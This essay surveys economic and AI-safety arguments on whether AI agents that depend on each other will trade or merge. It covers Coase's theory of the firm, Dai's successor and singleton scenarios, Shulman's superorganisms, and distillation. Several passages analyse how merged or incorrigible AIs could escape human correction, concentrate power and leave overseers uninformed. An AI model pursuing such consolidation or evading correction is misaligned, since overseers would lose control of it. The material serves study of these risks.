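# Merger and absorption among AI agents that depend on each other

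## Trading, depending and merging: the basic ideas

The economics chapter *The Coasean Singularity?* defines an AI agent as an autonomous system that perceives, reasons and acts on behalf of a human principal. Agents that buy from each other, or hand each other parts of a job, come to depend on each other. An old idea in political thought is that this kind of dependence keeps the peace between nations. But some firms and organisms that depended on each other have merged into one. AI agents may be able to merge more easily than either, since a programmer can copy an agent, blend it with another or build a new one to serve two principals. Whether their dependence would lead to lasting trade or to consolidation is an open question, and most of the ideas in the debate come from outside computer science.

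### Gentle commerce

The thesis that trade makes the parties more peaceful, because each gains from the other's survival, is called *doux commerce*, or "gentle commerce". In *Book Twenty* (2024 edition) of *The Spirit of the Laws*, first published in 1748, Montesquieu wrote that commerce naturally inclines nations to peace because two nations that trade become dependent on each other, one with an interest in buying and the other in selling. Céline Spector, in an entry for a dictionary of Montesquieu's thought, finds two mechanisms behind the claim. Merchants carry knowledge of foreign customs, which wears down prejudice, and bargaining trains people to consider the other side's interests, whereas in war one side's gain is the other's loss. Spector also points out that force became less effective once merchants could move their wealth abroad by bill of exchange, since a prince who tried to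 seize it was likely to find it gone.

Modern versions of the argument rely less on manners and more on incentives. War deprives trading partners of their trade, so the more they trade, the more they stand to lose. The economics blogger DBx (2022) argues in *Quotation of the Day* that commerce makes peace more likely, though it does not guarantee peace and its absence does not guarantee war. Montesquieu had reservations too. He admired England as a trading nation but still expected it to be jealous, suffering more from its neighbours' prosperity than it enjoyed its own. The introduction to his thought by Essential Scholars (2023) adds that commerce also created opportunities for imperialism and colonialism, which can end with one trading partner governing the other.

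The thesis explains why a nation that needs its neighbour's grain would not want the fields burned, but not why it would want the neighbour to keep owning them. Needing a partner's output is a reason to keep the partner's abilities intact, but someone else could run them. In a passage that Spector quotes, Montesquieu wrote that Europe is "but one nation made up of several", and that France and England need the wealth of Poland and Muscovy as one of their own provinces needs the others. Provinces do need each other and are mostly at peace, but they share one government, so his comparison gives little reason to think that mutual need keeps nations separate.

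So if trading nations stay separate, something besides mutual need must keep them that way. Conquest is expensive, people resist foreign rule, distant governors govern badly, and owners move portable wealth out of reach. These obstacles are large for human societies, but we can't assume that AI agents would face the same ones.

### Where a firm stops

Economists have a well-developed account of what keeps two organisations apart. It starts with *The Nature of the Firm*, in which Coase (1937) asked why anyone sets up an organisation that works by command if prices can coordinate production. Textbooks described an economy in which prices direct everything, so workers move to where their kind of labour earns more. Inside a company, though, a worker changes departments because a manager orders it.

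Coase's answer was that using the market has costs. The parties have to discover the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. A long contract saves some of that work, but the buyer cannot foresee exactly what he will want, so the contract sets only the limits of what the supplier must do and the buyer fills in the details later. The buyer is then giving directions, and the arrangement is close to employment. In a later article, quoted in notes at San José State University, Coase listed what a market transaction requires: finding a partner, negotiating, drawing up the contract, and checking that the other side keeps to it. Economists call the costs of all these steps transaction costs.

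Coase then asked why one big firm does not produce everything. He gave three possible reasons. The cost of organising each additional task may rise as a firm takes on more. Managers may make worse use of people and equipment. And some inputs may cost a large firm more, for instance because able people would rather run a small business than a department. A firm therefore grows until organising one more task inside costs as much as buying it from outside.

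A restaurant can buy its bread or bake it. Buying involves placing orders, checking deliveries and occasionally disputing an invoice, while baking requires an oven, a baker and some of the owner's attention before dawn. Most restaurants buy their bread but make their own soup, which adds little to the kitchen's existing work. Economists call each such choice a make-or-buy decision.

The owner could also buy the whole bakery, and this is the case that bears most directly on mergers. Coase noticed that a buyer who wants to be rid of the market dealings with a supplier has to take over all of the supplier's work. If the restaurant takes over only the ovens, it still has to buy the dough from somebody. Write *a* for what it would cost the buyer to organise the supplier's work, *b* for what it costs the supplier to organise the same work, and *m* for the cost of dealing with each other across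 a market. A takeover pays only when

*a* − *b* < *m*

Suppose the ordering, checking and arguing cost £50 a week. An owner should offer to buy the bakery if running it less well than the baker does would cost only £30 a week, but should keep buying bread if it would cost £200.

How badly the restaurant needs bread does not appear in the inequality. Need gives it a reason to deal with the bakery, and the comparison of costs determines whether to trade or merge. Need can still matter indirectly, by raising *m*. Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 economics prize for his work on this question, argued that haggling becomes expensive when neither side can easily find another partner. Each is then open to hold-up, which means pressing a partner for better terms after that partner has made an investment worth little elsewhere. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the award,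 Williamson expected firms to replace markets where dealings are complex and the parties depend on each other. He thus treated mutual need as a reason to merge, which is close to the reverse of Montesquieu's *doux commerce* inference that it gives two separate parties a reason to live in peace.

The other side of the inequality is agency costs, the losses inside one organisation when its members do not share its aims or its information. A salaried baker has less reason to watch the ovens than a baker who owns them. In a talk of December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge gave the example of a pharaoh who cannot lead every campaign and has to appoint a general, who may then decide to take the throne. Williamson worried more about executives who use their authority to exploit subordinates. In each case the trouble arises because people remain separate after their organisations have joined,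 with their own interests and private knowledge. AI agents might not have to remain separate in that sense.

New technology can move the boundary of the firm either way. Coase observed in a note that most inventions change both the cost of organising and the cost of using the market. The telephone, for example, would shrink firms if it reduced the cost of buying more than the cost of managing. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies the same comparison to companies that sell AI products for accounting, law or healthcare. Customers used to buy a finished bundle because fitting together parts from several providers was too much trouble. An agent that does the fitting makes the bundle less attractive. But an agent that can coordinate outside suppliers can presumably coordinate departments too, so the cost of organising may also fall, and *m* is only one of the quantities that matter.

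### The comparison from biology

In endosymbiosis, one organism lives inside the cells of another. The best-known example is the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that extracts energy from food, which descends from a free-living bacterium. People who write about AI agents use this example because the partners were different, each supplied something the other lacked, and they eventually became a single organism. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, reports that many participants at an Artificial Life conference in Kyoto drew on symbiogenesis, the formation of a new organism from such a partnership.

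Millidge instead prefers comparisons to multicellular animals and to slime moulds, whose cells gather to reproduce and then disperse. Both fit an agent that teams up with others of its own kind. Endosymbiosis is a closer parallel for two different agents that meet each other's needs. It can be described as either a partnership or a capture, since the bacterium's descendants still divide inside the cell but cannot live outside it.

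### Five things "merging" can mean

Writers on AI use the word for operations that have little in common.

The mildest form of merger is a change of owner or controller. One company buys another and puts both companies' agents under the same instructions, but the agents remain two programs with separate memories and jobs. Human firms often change hands in this way. According to the Nobel Prize summary, when a company sells off one of its units, the work may go on much as before.

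A jointly built successor goes much further. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a post to a mailing list on advanced AI, described two AIs that create a third and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Dai stated the successor's aims in terms of utility functions, which are numerical rankings of outcomes that an agent acts to maximise in expectation. If the two originals have utility functions U₁ and U₂, the successor maximises a weighted average:

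U = *w*U₁ + (1 − *w*)U₂

The two AIs have to agree on the weight *w*, which is between 0 and 1. A commenter on Millidge's talk gave the example of an AI that wants paperclips and holds 99% of the bargaining power, and another that wants staples and holds 1%. They could build a successor that cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples, and both could be better off. Dai also considered a version in which each existing AI rewrites itself to pursue the common function, instead of building a third AI.

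People could make the same sort of deal. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers two states, companies or individuals who might build one AI system to serve them both. If they cannot agree on how it should act, each may be better off with its own system, and between states that could lead to an arms race.

Machine-learning engineers use "merging" more literally. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines weight merging as combining the parameters of several trained networks (the numbers adjusted during training) into one model, without further training. The simplest method is to average the parameters. This works best on models adapted from the same starting model; plain averaging of two networks with separate origins usually wrecks both sets of abilities. Averaging the parameters also does not average the models' aims. Nothing in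 the procedure corresponds to the weight *w* that Dai's two AIs would negotiate, and engineers have to test a merged model to learn how it behaves.

Distillation copies an agent's abilities without changing the agent itself. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, until the student acquires the teacher's abilities. Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and they may also distil a rival's. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. When US agencies later made similar accusations, China's Commerce Ministry called them groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique used worldwide, as Chen and Li reported in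 *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). A student that shares its teacher's base model can also pick up the teacher's preferences and dispositions, even from data that developers have filtered to remove every trace of them. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates this effect on seven new tasks.

Finally, an agent may replace its partner with copies of itself. Millidge's pharaoh had to trust a general, but an AI in the same position could send an exact copy of its own mind and would no longer need the general.

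These operations differ in whose agreement they require and in what becomes of the agents.

| Operation | Whose consent it needs | What becomes of the separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Common ownership or control | The owners' | Both continue, under one direction |
| Jointly built successor | Both agents', or their principals' | Both hand over everything they act with, and end as independent parties |
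| Weight merging | That of whoever holds both sets of parameters | The originals survive as files unless someone deletes them |
| Distillation | None from the teacher, if the student's developer can get at its outputs | Both continue, but the student needs the teacher less |
| Replacement by copies | None from the agent that loses its place | The replaced agent loses its function, and ends if nobody keeps running it |

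Two agents merge when they come under one set of aims and one control, on terms they both accept. One agent absorbs another when it takes over functions or resources without the other's consent and uses them for its own aims. The clearest example of a merger is a successor that both agents build together, and the clearest example of an absorption is the replacement of one agent by copies of the other. A change of owner can be either. The distinction is less clear when power is very unequal, as when an agent consents to a 1% share mainly because it would otherwise be replaced.

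Distillation and replacement also bear on the old thesis about peace in a way Montesquieu had no reason to consider, because both can end one party's need for the other while the other still exists. A teacher whose abilities have passed to its student has lost whatever protection it had from being needed, and it may have had no say in this.

People defend four views of where this leads. Dai proposed the merger view, in which agents that gain from cooperating will agree to pool their aims in one successor to avoid the difficulty of dealing with each other. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier expects a great many specialised agents to keep trading, because AI makes bargaining easy. Others expect absorption, in which a stronger agent takes or copies what it needs from a weaker one and gives it no say in what happens next. Some hope for unions in which agents join a larger whole but remain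 distinct.

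## The case that AI agents will merge

Two parties that trade incur costs from dealing with each other every time they make a deal. Dai listed three of these costs in 2008: bargaining, enforcing contracts, and missing out on good deals because each side hides information from the other. Two companies that merge avoid these costs but take on agency costs, which are also ongoing.

Dai argued that two AIs could do better by building a joint successor. The successor would have a single set of aims, so it would not need to monitor staff with other interests. The two AIs would need to check that it will pursue the aims they agreed on, but only once, while they are building it. Dai expected this to be much easier than establishing what code an existing AI is running, presumably because both parties can see what goes into a program they write together.

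Suppose the restaurant and the bakery are both run by AIs. Dealing with each other still costs them £50 a week, and they could build and check a successor for £5,000. The successor would pay for itself in 100 weeks. If trade costs *m* a week, the relationship will last *T* weeks and the successor costs *V* once, then, leaving interest aside, merging pays when

*V* < *m* × *T*

For a single purchase, the right-hand side is tiny, so the AIs should just trade. But it grows with every week they expect to keep needing each other, which gives them a stronger reason to merge.

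The calculation assumes that the successor's aims won't change after they are checked. If they can drift as the successor learns, someone has to keep checking them, but the two AIs will have already handed over everything they could have used to correct it.

Dai thought merging would continue after the first two AIs combined. A successor that still has to trade with other AIs is in the same position as its makers were, and can merge again. Dai concluded that any society of AIs may merge voluntarily into a singleton, a single decision-making agency that no rival can challenge. If AIs rewrote themselves instead of building a successor, a trusted third party might verify that they had all done so. Dai noticed that this kind of merging could stop when only two blocs remained, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

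Two months later, Dai (2008) added a complication in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. Two AIs that are rational by the standards of decision theory may find no rational successor that both accept, yet agree on an irrational one. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) raises the more basic objection that AIs may have no explicit utility functions to combine. It compares AIs that read each other's source code to people who try to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. The comparison fits today's language models fairly well, because whatever aims they have are spread across billions of parameters, and a partner could not simply read them off. If that remains true, AIs can't make the single easy check that Dai's 2008 argument depends on.

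### One AI in many copies

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, described another route to consolidation, which needs neither explicit utility functions nor a negotiated compromise. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. If every worker in a company were a copy of one AGI that tries to do what the chief executive wants, the copies would share the same aims from the start and would not need to agree on them.

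Companies in many industries benefit from size, because a large company spreads its fixed costs over more sales and some products become more useful as more people use them. But companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Dai blames most of this cost on people wanting different things, which leads employees to look after their own careers, managers to audit them, and both to spend effort on appearances. A company staffed by copies of one AGI would avoid almost all of this cost and could keep growing. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* says that, for efficiency alone, it might be best to have such copies control everything.

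Part of the expected gain comes from mergers between monopolies in different industries. Once merged, they can charge each other only marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Suppose one company makes all the batteries, at a cost of £2 each, and another makes all the lamps. Each lamp needs one battery, and the lamp maker has no other costs. Nobody will pay £10 for a lamp, but every £1 off that price brings in another thousand buyers. The battery maker earns most by charging £6, and the lamp maker then earns most by charging £8. They sell 2,000 lamps and make £12,000 between them. If they merge, the lamp division gets its batteries for £2, and the most profitable price for a lamp falls from £8 to £6. Sales double to 4,000 and the joint profit rises to £16,000.

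Human companies can merge in this way too. They can also get much of the gain without merging, for example if the lamp maker pays a fixed yearly fee and then buys batteries at cost. But both arrangements depend on honest figures. A battery division may overstate its costs to get a bigger budget, and a lamp maker will not tell its supplier the most it would pay. Economists call this problem asymmetric information. In the comments on the 2019 post, Dai attributed it to differing aims, because people with different values often cannot just ask each other for the truth. Copies of one AGI could ask each other and believe the answers.

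For the AIs that the copies displace, this second route is closer to absorption than to the merger described in the 2008 post. The owners of the acquired companies may sell willingly and get a good price, but the displaced AIs have not agreed to the takeover.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made much of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that a commenter on Dai's post quoted. Bostrom observed that bureaucracy and agency problems, including leaks of trade secrets, offset some of the advantages of size in human organisations. An AI's modules need not have preferences that conflict with those of the whole system, so an AI project could avoid many of these losses. It would also have no disgruntled employees for a rival to poach or bribe.

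*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) develops a similar idea for emulations, software copies of particular human brains. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. An employer could save an emulation's state at its most alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Members of a superorganism would consent to being deleted, which an emulation that cared about its own survival would resist. Frequent deletion also removes each copy before its loyalties have time to drift.

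Emulations are cheap to copy, so competition would drive their wages down to the cost of renting their hardware. Even a modest advantage in productivity would then let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computers. Shulman (2010) extended the argument to intelligent programs in general in a talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

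Shulman also described how two superorganisms that distrust each other could enforce a treaty by sending out joint inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. Each member could raise an alarm independently, all messages would be short and public, and the teams would regularly return to an earlier saved state so that they could not carry secrets home. With enough of these teams, many superorganisms could integrate into a singleton. This might also resolve the impasse between Dai's two remaining blocs, because the joint teams would serve as the missing third party. It depends on both sides being able to protect the teams' software from tampering.

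### Shared aims and poor coordination

The economist Robin Hanson thought Shulman had overrated shared values, writing in *Shulman On Superorgs* that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". He noted that values in living things and human organisations match closely on small scales, such as within a single brain or team, but much less on larger ones. Parts of a big system that adapt to different circumstances may develop different values, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

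Hanson's other objection was that copies of one emulation that work at different jobs will learn different things, and it may be hard to combine everything they learned in one mind. A single version that is best on average could be much worse at each job than the best specialist. Hanson added that property rights, contracts and trade already deliver most of the gains Shulman was after. Emulations would need property rights anyway to stop theft between unrelated groups, and extending those rights to copies within a group would cost little. Hanson accepted that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's, but saw no reason for them to grow to the size of a civilisation.

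Dai agreed that emulations face a trade-off. If an employer picks the best person for each job and copies them all, the workforce will have many different values. But a copy of an AGI could specialise and probably still keep the values of the whole, so Dai expected groups of AGIs to grow larger than groups of emulations. Dai admitted that Hanson's remark about value matching left some uncertainty, but could not find where Hanson had listed the other factors, and asked but got no reply. Dai also argued more generally that AI designers can try out many more kinds of mind than evolution has, and will look for ones that coordinate well because coordination is a competitive advantage.

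Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested one of the missing factors in a newsletter summary of Dai's post. Shah found the argument compelling for human-level systems that reliably do what their overseers intend. But in Shah's experience of large companies, the difficulty was that the company's plan, so far as it had one, was too large and complex for anyone to understand easily, not that employees had different aims from the company. Copies with identical aims would still have to tell each other what was going on, and that could take a lot of work.

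Dai replied with what Hanson had called the "divisions" model. Each division works like a separate company, and a chief executive steps in only on the rare occasions when coordinating them would be worthwhile, for instance to make them charge each other efficient prices. Nobody has to understand the whole plan. The merged company would do at least as well as separate companies, and slightly better whenever the chief executive found something to improve.

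Shah also saw a drawback in this. Separate companies fail one at a time, which shows which of them are good at their work, whereas the divisions of one company survive or fail together. Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts, so the company could close the ones that lost money. Shah had been assuming that each division would become the only supplier of what it made, so the company couldn't replace it. But Shah wasn't sure this would happen and guessed that the effect was small. By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest hurt companies more than communication problems do.

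The divisions model is a good answer to Shah, but it also makes the merger view less dramatic. Agents that had merged could keep trading every day as divisions with their own accounts, buying from one another at internal prices, and this would look much like an economy of separate firms. The differences would be who can overrule the divisions and whether any division has aims of its own to defend.

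### Firms made of software

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, imagines such an organisation from the inside. In their example, copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace the company's 30,000 middle managers. The central AI sends out smaller, specialised copies made by distillation and later takes back what they have learned, perhaps through written summaries, through shared internal representations, or by editing its own parameters. Patel was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how firms of AGIs will work.

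Taking back what the copies have learned matters because it would answer Hanson's worry about specialists. It is also the least certain step, although the copies' shared starting point should help.

Patel also uses a puzzle from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent companies do not clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that companies consist of people, and nobody can copy people. A firm made of software could copy its best engineer or a whole team that works well together. Patel then adapts Coase's question, asking why such a firm would pay another firm's markup when it could replicate that firm's skills internally.

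The essay expects much larger firms, but not a single firm that runs the whole economy, because internal plans need some outside test, which profits and losses now provide. It adds in a footnote that the conflict between owners and managers would get worse, because the AI executives would know everything about the company while the shareholders would know about as little as they do today. Merging may therefore remove agency costs among the AIs but leave a larger one between the AIs and the people they work for.

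Patel later discussed the AI industry with the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, in an episode titled *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. They could not settle whether anything would counter the forces pushing the industry towards centralisation. However, those forces concentrate computing power in a few companies, which can happen without any AIs merging.

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reach a milder conclusion with a formal model in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They start from Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. For example, a café manager knows what the neighbourhood likes to eat, but head office does not. AI can turn more of that knowledge into data that head office can own, and can process far more of it than human planners could. They therefore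 predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, though they also discuss conditions that would still favour decentralisation. They find early evidence largely consistent with the prediction.

The AI researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel makes the most sweeping statement of the merger view in *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* (2025), a reply to a post by Krier. Krier had written that most innovation comes from cooperation and competition, not from a lone genius. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that people collaborate through markets because they cannot combine their minds. Prices are useful because information about what people want is hidden, and contracts are useful because nobody can directly verify a promise. On this view, AGIs that could copy skills and inspect one another would need neither, so economists who ask how AGIs will trade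 should first ask "why would they remain separate enough to need trade?"

Gietelink Oldenziel's evidence is that a few general models are the best at nearly every task, and that each new version absorbs what specialised systems could do. Commenters answered that even a general model needs context for each job. One copy reads a company's internal documents, another learns a client's habits, and some of this information is secret. Pasting it all into one copy would eventually fill its context window. Gietelink Oldenziel thought that most jobs require little context, since people become competent at them within about three years and much of what they learn is general skill that an AGI would already have. The main disagreement was whether new and important contexts will appear faster than a single model can learn them.

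AIs with similar abilities can still have different aims. Two companies can already have copies of the same model bargain against each other, because each copy follows its own company's instructions. As long as AIs work for different people, the simple answer to Gietelink Oldenziel's question is that they remain separate because their principals do. For the AIs to merge, their principals would also have to combine, or lose control of them.

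### Pressure from competitors

Competition might force the principals to combine. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* predicts that some countries will nationalise everything productive and put it under a single AGI, which might answer to a supreme leader or a small group. If central control is more efficient, these countries would outcompete those that refused. Dai recalled that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy looked likely to overtake theirs, and conceded that this episode is also a warning against predicting the future from theory.

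Shah questioned whether countries compete on efficiency. Inefficiency can bankrupt a company, but a country carries on, perhaps with a new government if the voters are unhappy. Shah agreed that military rivalry would create pressure to centralise. Without that rivalry, governments compete mainly to please voters, and nothing eliminates the ones with slower economies.

Dai first answered that countries ultimately compete for a say in what happens to the universe, and that the less efficient ones would lose bargaining power even if they survived. Shah pointed out that governments would have to foresee this and act on it, since no feedback would push them to do so in the meantime. Dai then said his first answer was an oversimplification and named more immediate pressures: authoritarian governments that already want more control, weak laws against economic concentration, and the desire of leaders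 and voters for power and prestige. A country that resisted all these pressures but fell far behind would have little influence on the outcome.

The prediction therefore depends mostly on how large the advantage is. Countries tolerate small differences in growth for generations, but Shulman was thinking of economies that double every few weeks. At that speed, a modest lead soon becomes military dominance, and other countries might drop their restrictions on superorganisms rather than fall behind.

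Competition law is the obvious obstacle to mergers within a country. Shah noted that monopolies today would often like to merge but the law prevents them. Dai suggested that countries limit the size of companies partly because monopolies are inefficient, and that this reason would weaken if merged companies run by AGIs were efficient, although the public would still fear concentrated power. Dai also thought that a merger between monopolies in different industries might not technically break a rule against lessening competition, but Shah guessed that courts would apply the spirit of the law. Shah was more worried about governments, which can centralise an economy without a competition authority's approval.

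### Law, and AIs that people can correct

Dai drew two further conclusions in another 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. One concerns Hanson's hope that human laws could protect people from much more capable machines. Hanson compared humanity to a pensioner choosing a country to retire in. Pensioners have few skills to offer, so they mainly want neighbours who respect property. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human savings, they have a reason to uphold those laws. Dai replied that AIs able to combine their utility functions would not need laws among themselves, so work to carry today's legal institutions into the AI era would probably be futile.

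That conclusion depends on how far the merging goes. If AIs merge into several large blocs and stop there, the blocs will still need rules for dealing with one another, and they might find existing property law convenient. But they might not extend its protections to people.

Dai also argued that a corrigible AI, which lets people shut it down or change how it works, seemingly could not merge with an incorrigible one. If the merged AI accepted human correction, the incorrigible AI's goals would depend on what the other AI's overseers decided. If the merged AI did not accept correction, those overseers would lose control. The same problem arises between two AIs that answer to different people. If merging turns out to be a large advantage, corrigible AIs would be shut out of it and lose ground to incorrigible ones.

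Dai therefore held that a safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs. This problem arises in the 2008 kind of merger, in which AIs with different aims combine those aims. It does not arise for the copies in the economies-of-scale argument, which can all be corrigible to the same person and still work as one. An AI under human control can grow very large this way, but whoever controls it then controls everything it has taken over.

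## The case that separate agents will keep trading

Dai's case for merging depends on the cost of dealing with a separate party, so it weakens if that cost falls. The restaurant and the bakery spent £50 a week on their dealings, so a joint successor costing £5,000 paid for itself in 100 weeks. If better AI cut their weekly cost to 50p and the successor still cost £5,000, it would take about 192 years to pay for itself. Some people who expect separate agents to last argue that dealing costs will fall in this way. Others argue that a merged agent would work less well, even if it cost little to create.

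### Cheaper contracts

Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, builds on Coase's idea that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining took little time and money. It rarely does, but Krier imagines that everyone will have a personal AI agent that bargains in the background based on its owner's preferences.

One example is a diesel lorry crossing a town. A family with an asthmatic child lives on the shortest route, so their agent asks a high price for letting the lorry through. The lorry's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour, and either pays or reroutes the lorry. An automated escrow account can hold the money until both sides have kept their promises. If a factory wants to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a bargaining group almost instantly and name a single price. Krier thinks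 a deal that now costs $10,000 in legal fees might one day cost pennies.

These agents stay separate partly because they serve people whose interests conflict. Krier also expects specialisation, because running a very general model on every small task is expensive and developers will compress general models into cheaper ones. The specialists need not be better than the general model, as long as they cost less to run. But one company could own them all, so running costs are a better explanation for having many programs than for having many owners.

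Krier concedes that the arrangement needs a state. Courts have to make the lorry's owner pay, and someone has to decide whether residents start with a right to clean air or drivers with a right to the road. Krier also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that rulers cannot credibly promise not to abuse their power, because nobody outside the state can hold them to it. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would discourage abuse. AI agents would face the same difficulty if one of them became strong enough to ignore the courts.

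*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) explains how cheaper coordination could break up companies. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds such systems, so they have a stake in the answer. Suppose a business uses software from *n* suppliers, and each program has to work with all the others. Engineers may have to maintain *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, which is 45 for 10 suppliers and 4,950 for 100. If every supplier follows one shared protocol, each needs only one connection, so 100 suppliers need 100. The paper's main example of such a protocol is the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data.

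Someone still has to check the work. For a job that involves *k* suppliers, Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of checking as

*bk*ᵞ + *dqk*²

The first term is the cost of checking each supplier's work separately. It grows more slowly than the number of suppliers if tests can be reused (γ < 1). The second term is the cost of checking that the suppliers' results agree with one another, where *q* is the share of suppliers whose results have to agree. With *b* = *d* = 1 and γ = ½, going from 4 suppliers to 16 raises the cost from 2 to 4 if no results have to agree, and from 10 to 132 if half of them do.

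Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect separate suppliers to do well in work such as research and drafting, where people can easily review and undo mistakes, and badly in bank ledgers and safety-critical control systems. Separate suppliers also have an advantage where knowledge changes quickly. A specialist in legal research can spread the cost of following new regulations over hundreds of clients, while an integrated company bears that cost alone in every field it covers. In fields where knowledge is stable, such as logistics and manufacturing, they expect AI to make companies larger, because it also makes a large staff easier to supervise. Their theory thus predicts consolidation in a good part of the economy, although it was built to explain why companies will break up. They assume that γ is below 1 and have not tested the model on company data.

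A shared protocol also does little to protect a specialist from the owner of the general agent that customers talk to. *Going Headless?* describes how that owner can take over the specialist's business by building its own version of the service, changing which tools its agent tries first, or learning from the requests that pass through, although business contracts often forbid training on customers' data. None of this requires the specialist's agreement. In 2023 Wolfram, which makes mathematical software, was a featured partner in OpenAI's plugin programme, which OpenAI later ended unilaterally.

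*Going Headless?* recommends that a firm give up its interface but keep whatever makes it answerable for its results. An accounting firm's clients pay partly for a licensed accountant's signature and for records that will satisfy a regulator, and an AI that has learned to do the accounts has neither. This is a good reason to expect a specialist to survive after its skills have become easy to copy. But it holds only as long as the law or the clients insist on a licensed signature, and it would not stop the general agent's owner from buying the accounting firm.

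### Knowledge on the spot

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave the classic reason why a central planner does worse than many separate traders. Much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances that soon change. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half-empty, and someone in a factory knows which machine is idle. A central board would receive such facts as statistics, which lump together items that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to decide.

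That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, which prices greatly condense. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price goes up. Users then use less tin and other producers make more substitutes, and hardly any of them need to know why the price rose.

Hayek's argument strongly supports spreading decisions out, but it gives weaker support for separate owners, since a company can also let its branch managers decide. Hayek thought that a single mind with all the data would have to give each scarce resource a numerical value to plan well. A unified AI would therefore probably need something like prices, but it could use them for its own accounts without trading with anyone. And Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to turn much local knowledge into data that head office can use.

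Commenters on *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* objected that even a general model needs context for each job, which is the AI version of Hayek's argument. If one copy of a model has a hospital's files and another has a shipping line's, they are in effect two specialists.

Gietelink Oldenziel held that most jobs need little context, and also replied that copies of a model can share context far more easily than people can. A summary is usually enough, and copies might later exchange their internal representations directly. One model could also hold the experience needed for both jobs and switch between them.

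The critics saw practical obstacles besides the limited context window. If models learn by changing their own parameters as they work, the copies will drift apart, and it may become impossible to pass on one skill without cloning the whole model. Another reader said that a borrowed skill, like borrowed software, takes work to fit in and may contain something harmful. The most persistent critic agreed that one model will be able to learn any single job quickly, but doubted that it could ever know all of them at once.

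On ordinary jobs, Gietelink Oldenziel seems to have the stronger argument. Much of what a new employee has to learn is or could be written down, and engineers tend to raise limits like memory. But rival companies would not let one model hold both their secret plans, however good its memory became. This barrier comes from the owners' conflicting interests, so it would disappear if the companies merged.

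### A test from outside

Gwern Branwen argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that even an organisation with all the relevant knowledge would need an outside test of its plans. Companies now routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables, so a shortage of computing power is a weaker objection to central planning than it was in Soviet times. The harder problem is choosing the right target. A company might aim for more daily users, which it can measure every morning, and still lose money. Bankruptcy is a slow and crude outside test that doesn't show which of a company's millions of decisions were to blame, but a company that keeps losing money can't avoid it indefinitely.

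Branwen's model for this is an experiment in which DeepMind researchers trained a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag in teams. Within each game the agents learned quickly from points, but an agent that only chases points may neglect its team and lose the match. So the researchers added a slower process, replacing weak agents after each set of matches with altered copies of stronger ones. The alterations included changes to how much the agents valued different kinds of points, so winning and losing matches corrected those values over time. Branwen thinks that profit and loss correct companies' internal targets in the same way.

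A test is not much use if whoever takes it can switch it off. Branwen also describes a failed attempt to make an artificial sense of pain for patients who could not feel injuries. Researchers built gloves and socks that warned of heat or pressure, but the patients ignored the warnings. When the researchers added electric shocks, patients turned the device off, did the dangerous thing and turned it on again.

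The usual reply is that a large organisation could create internal competition. *What fully automated firms will look like* suggests giving more capital and computing power to the departments that perform best, and Dai proposed divisions with separate accounts. The Japanese company Disco already charges its staff for using conference rooms. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) applies the idea to a single AI agent, which makes its decisions through a market among its parts.

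Internal competition would show head office which divisions are weak, and head office could close them. But head office also sets the rules and decides what counts as success, so, like the patient with the switch, it can reward itself without doing better. The divisions can't close a bad head office, but customers can if they have somewhere else to go.

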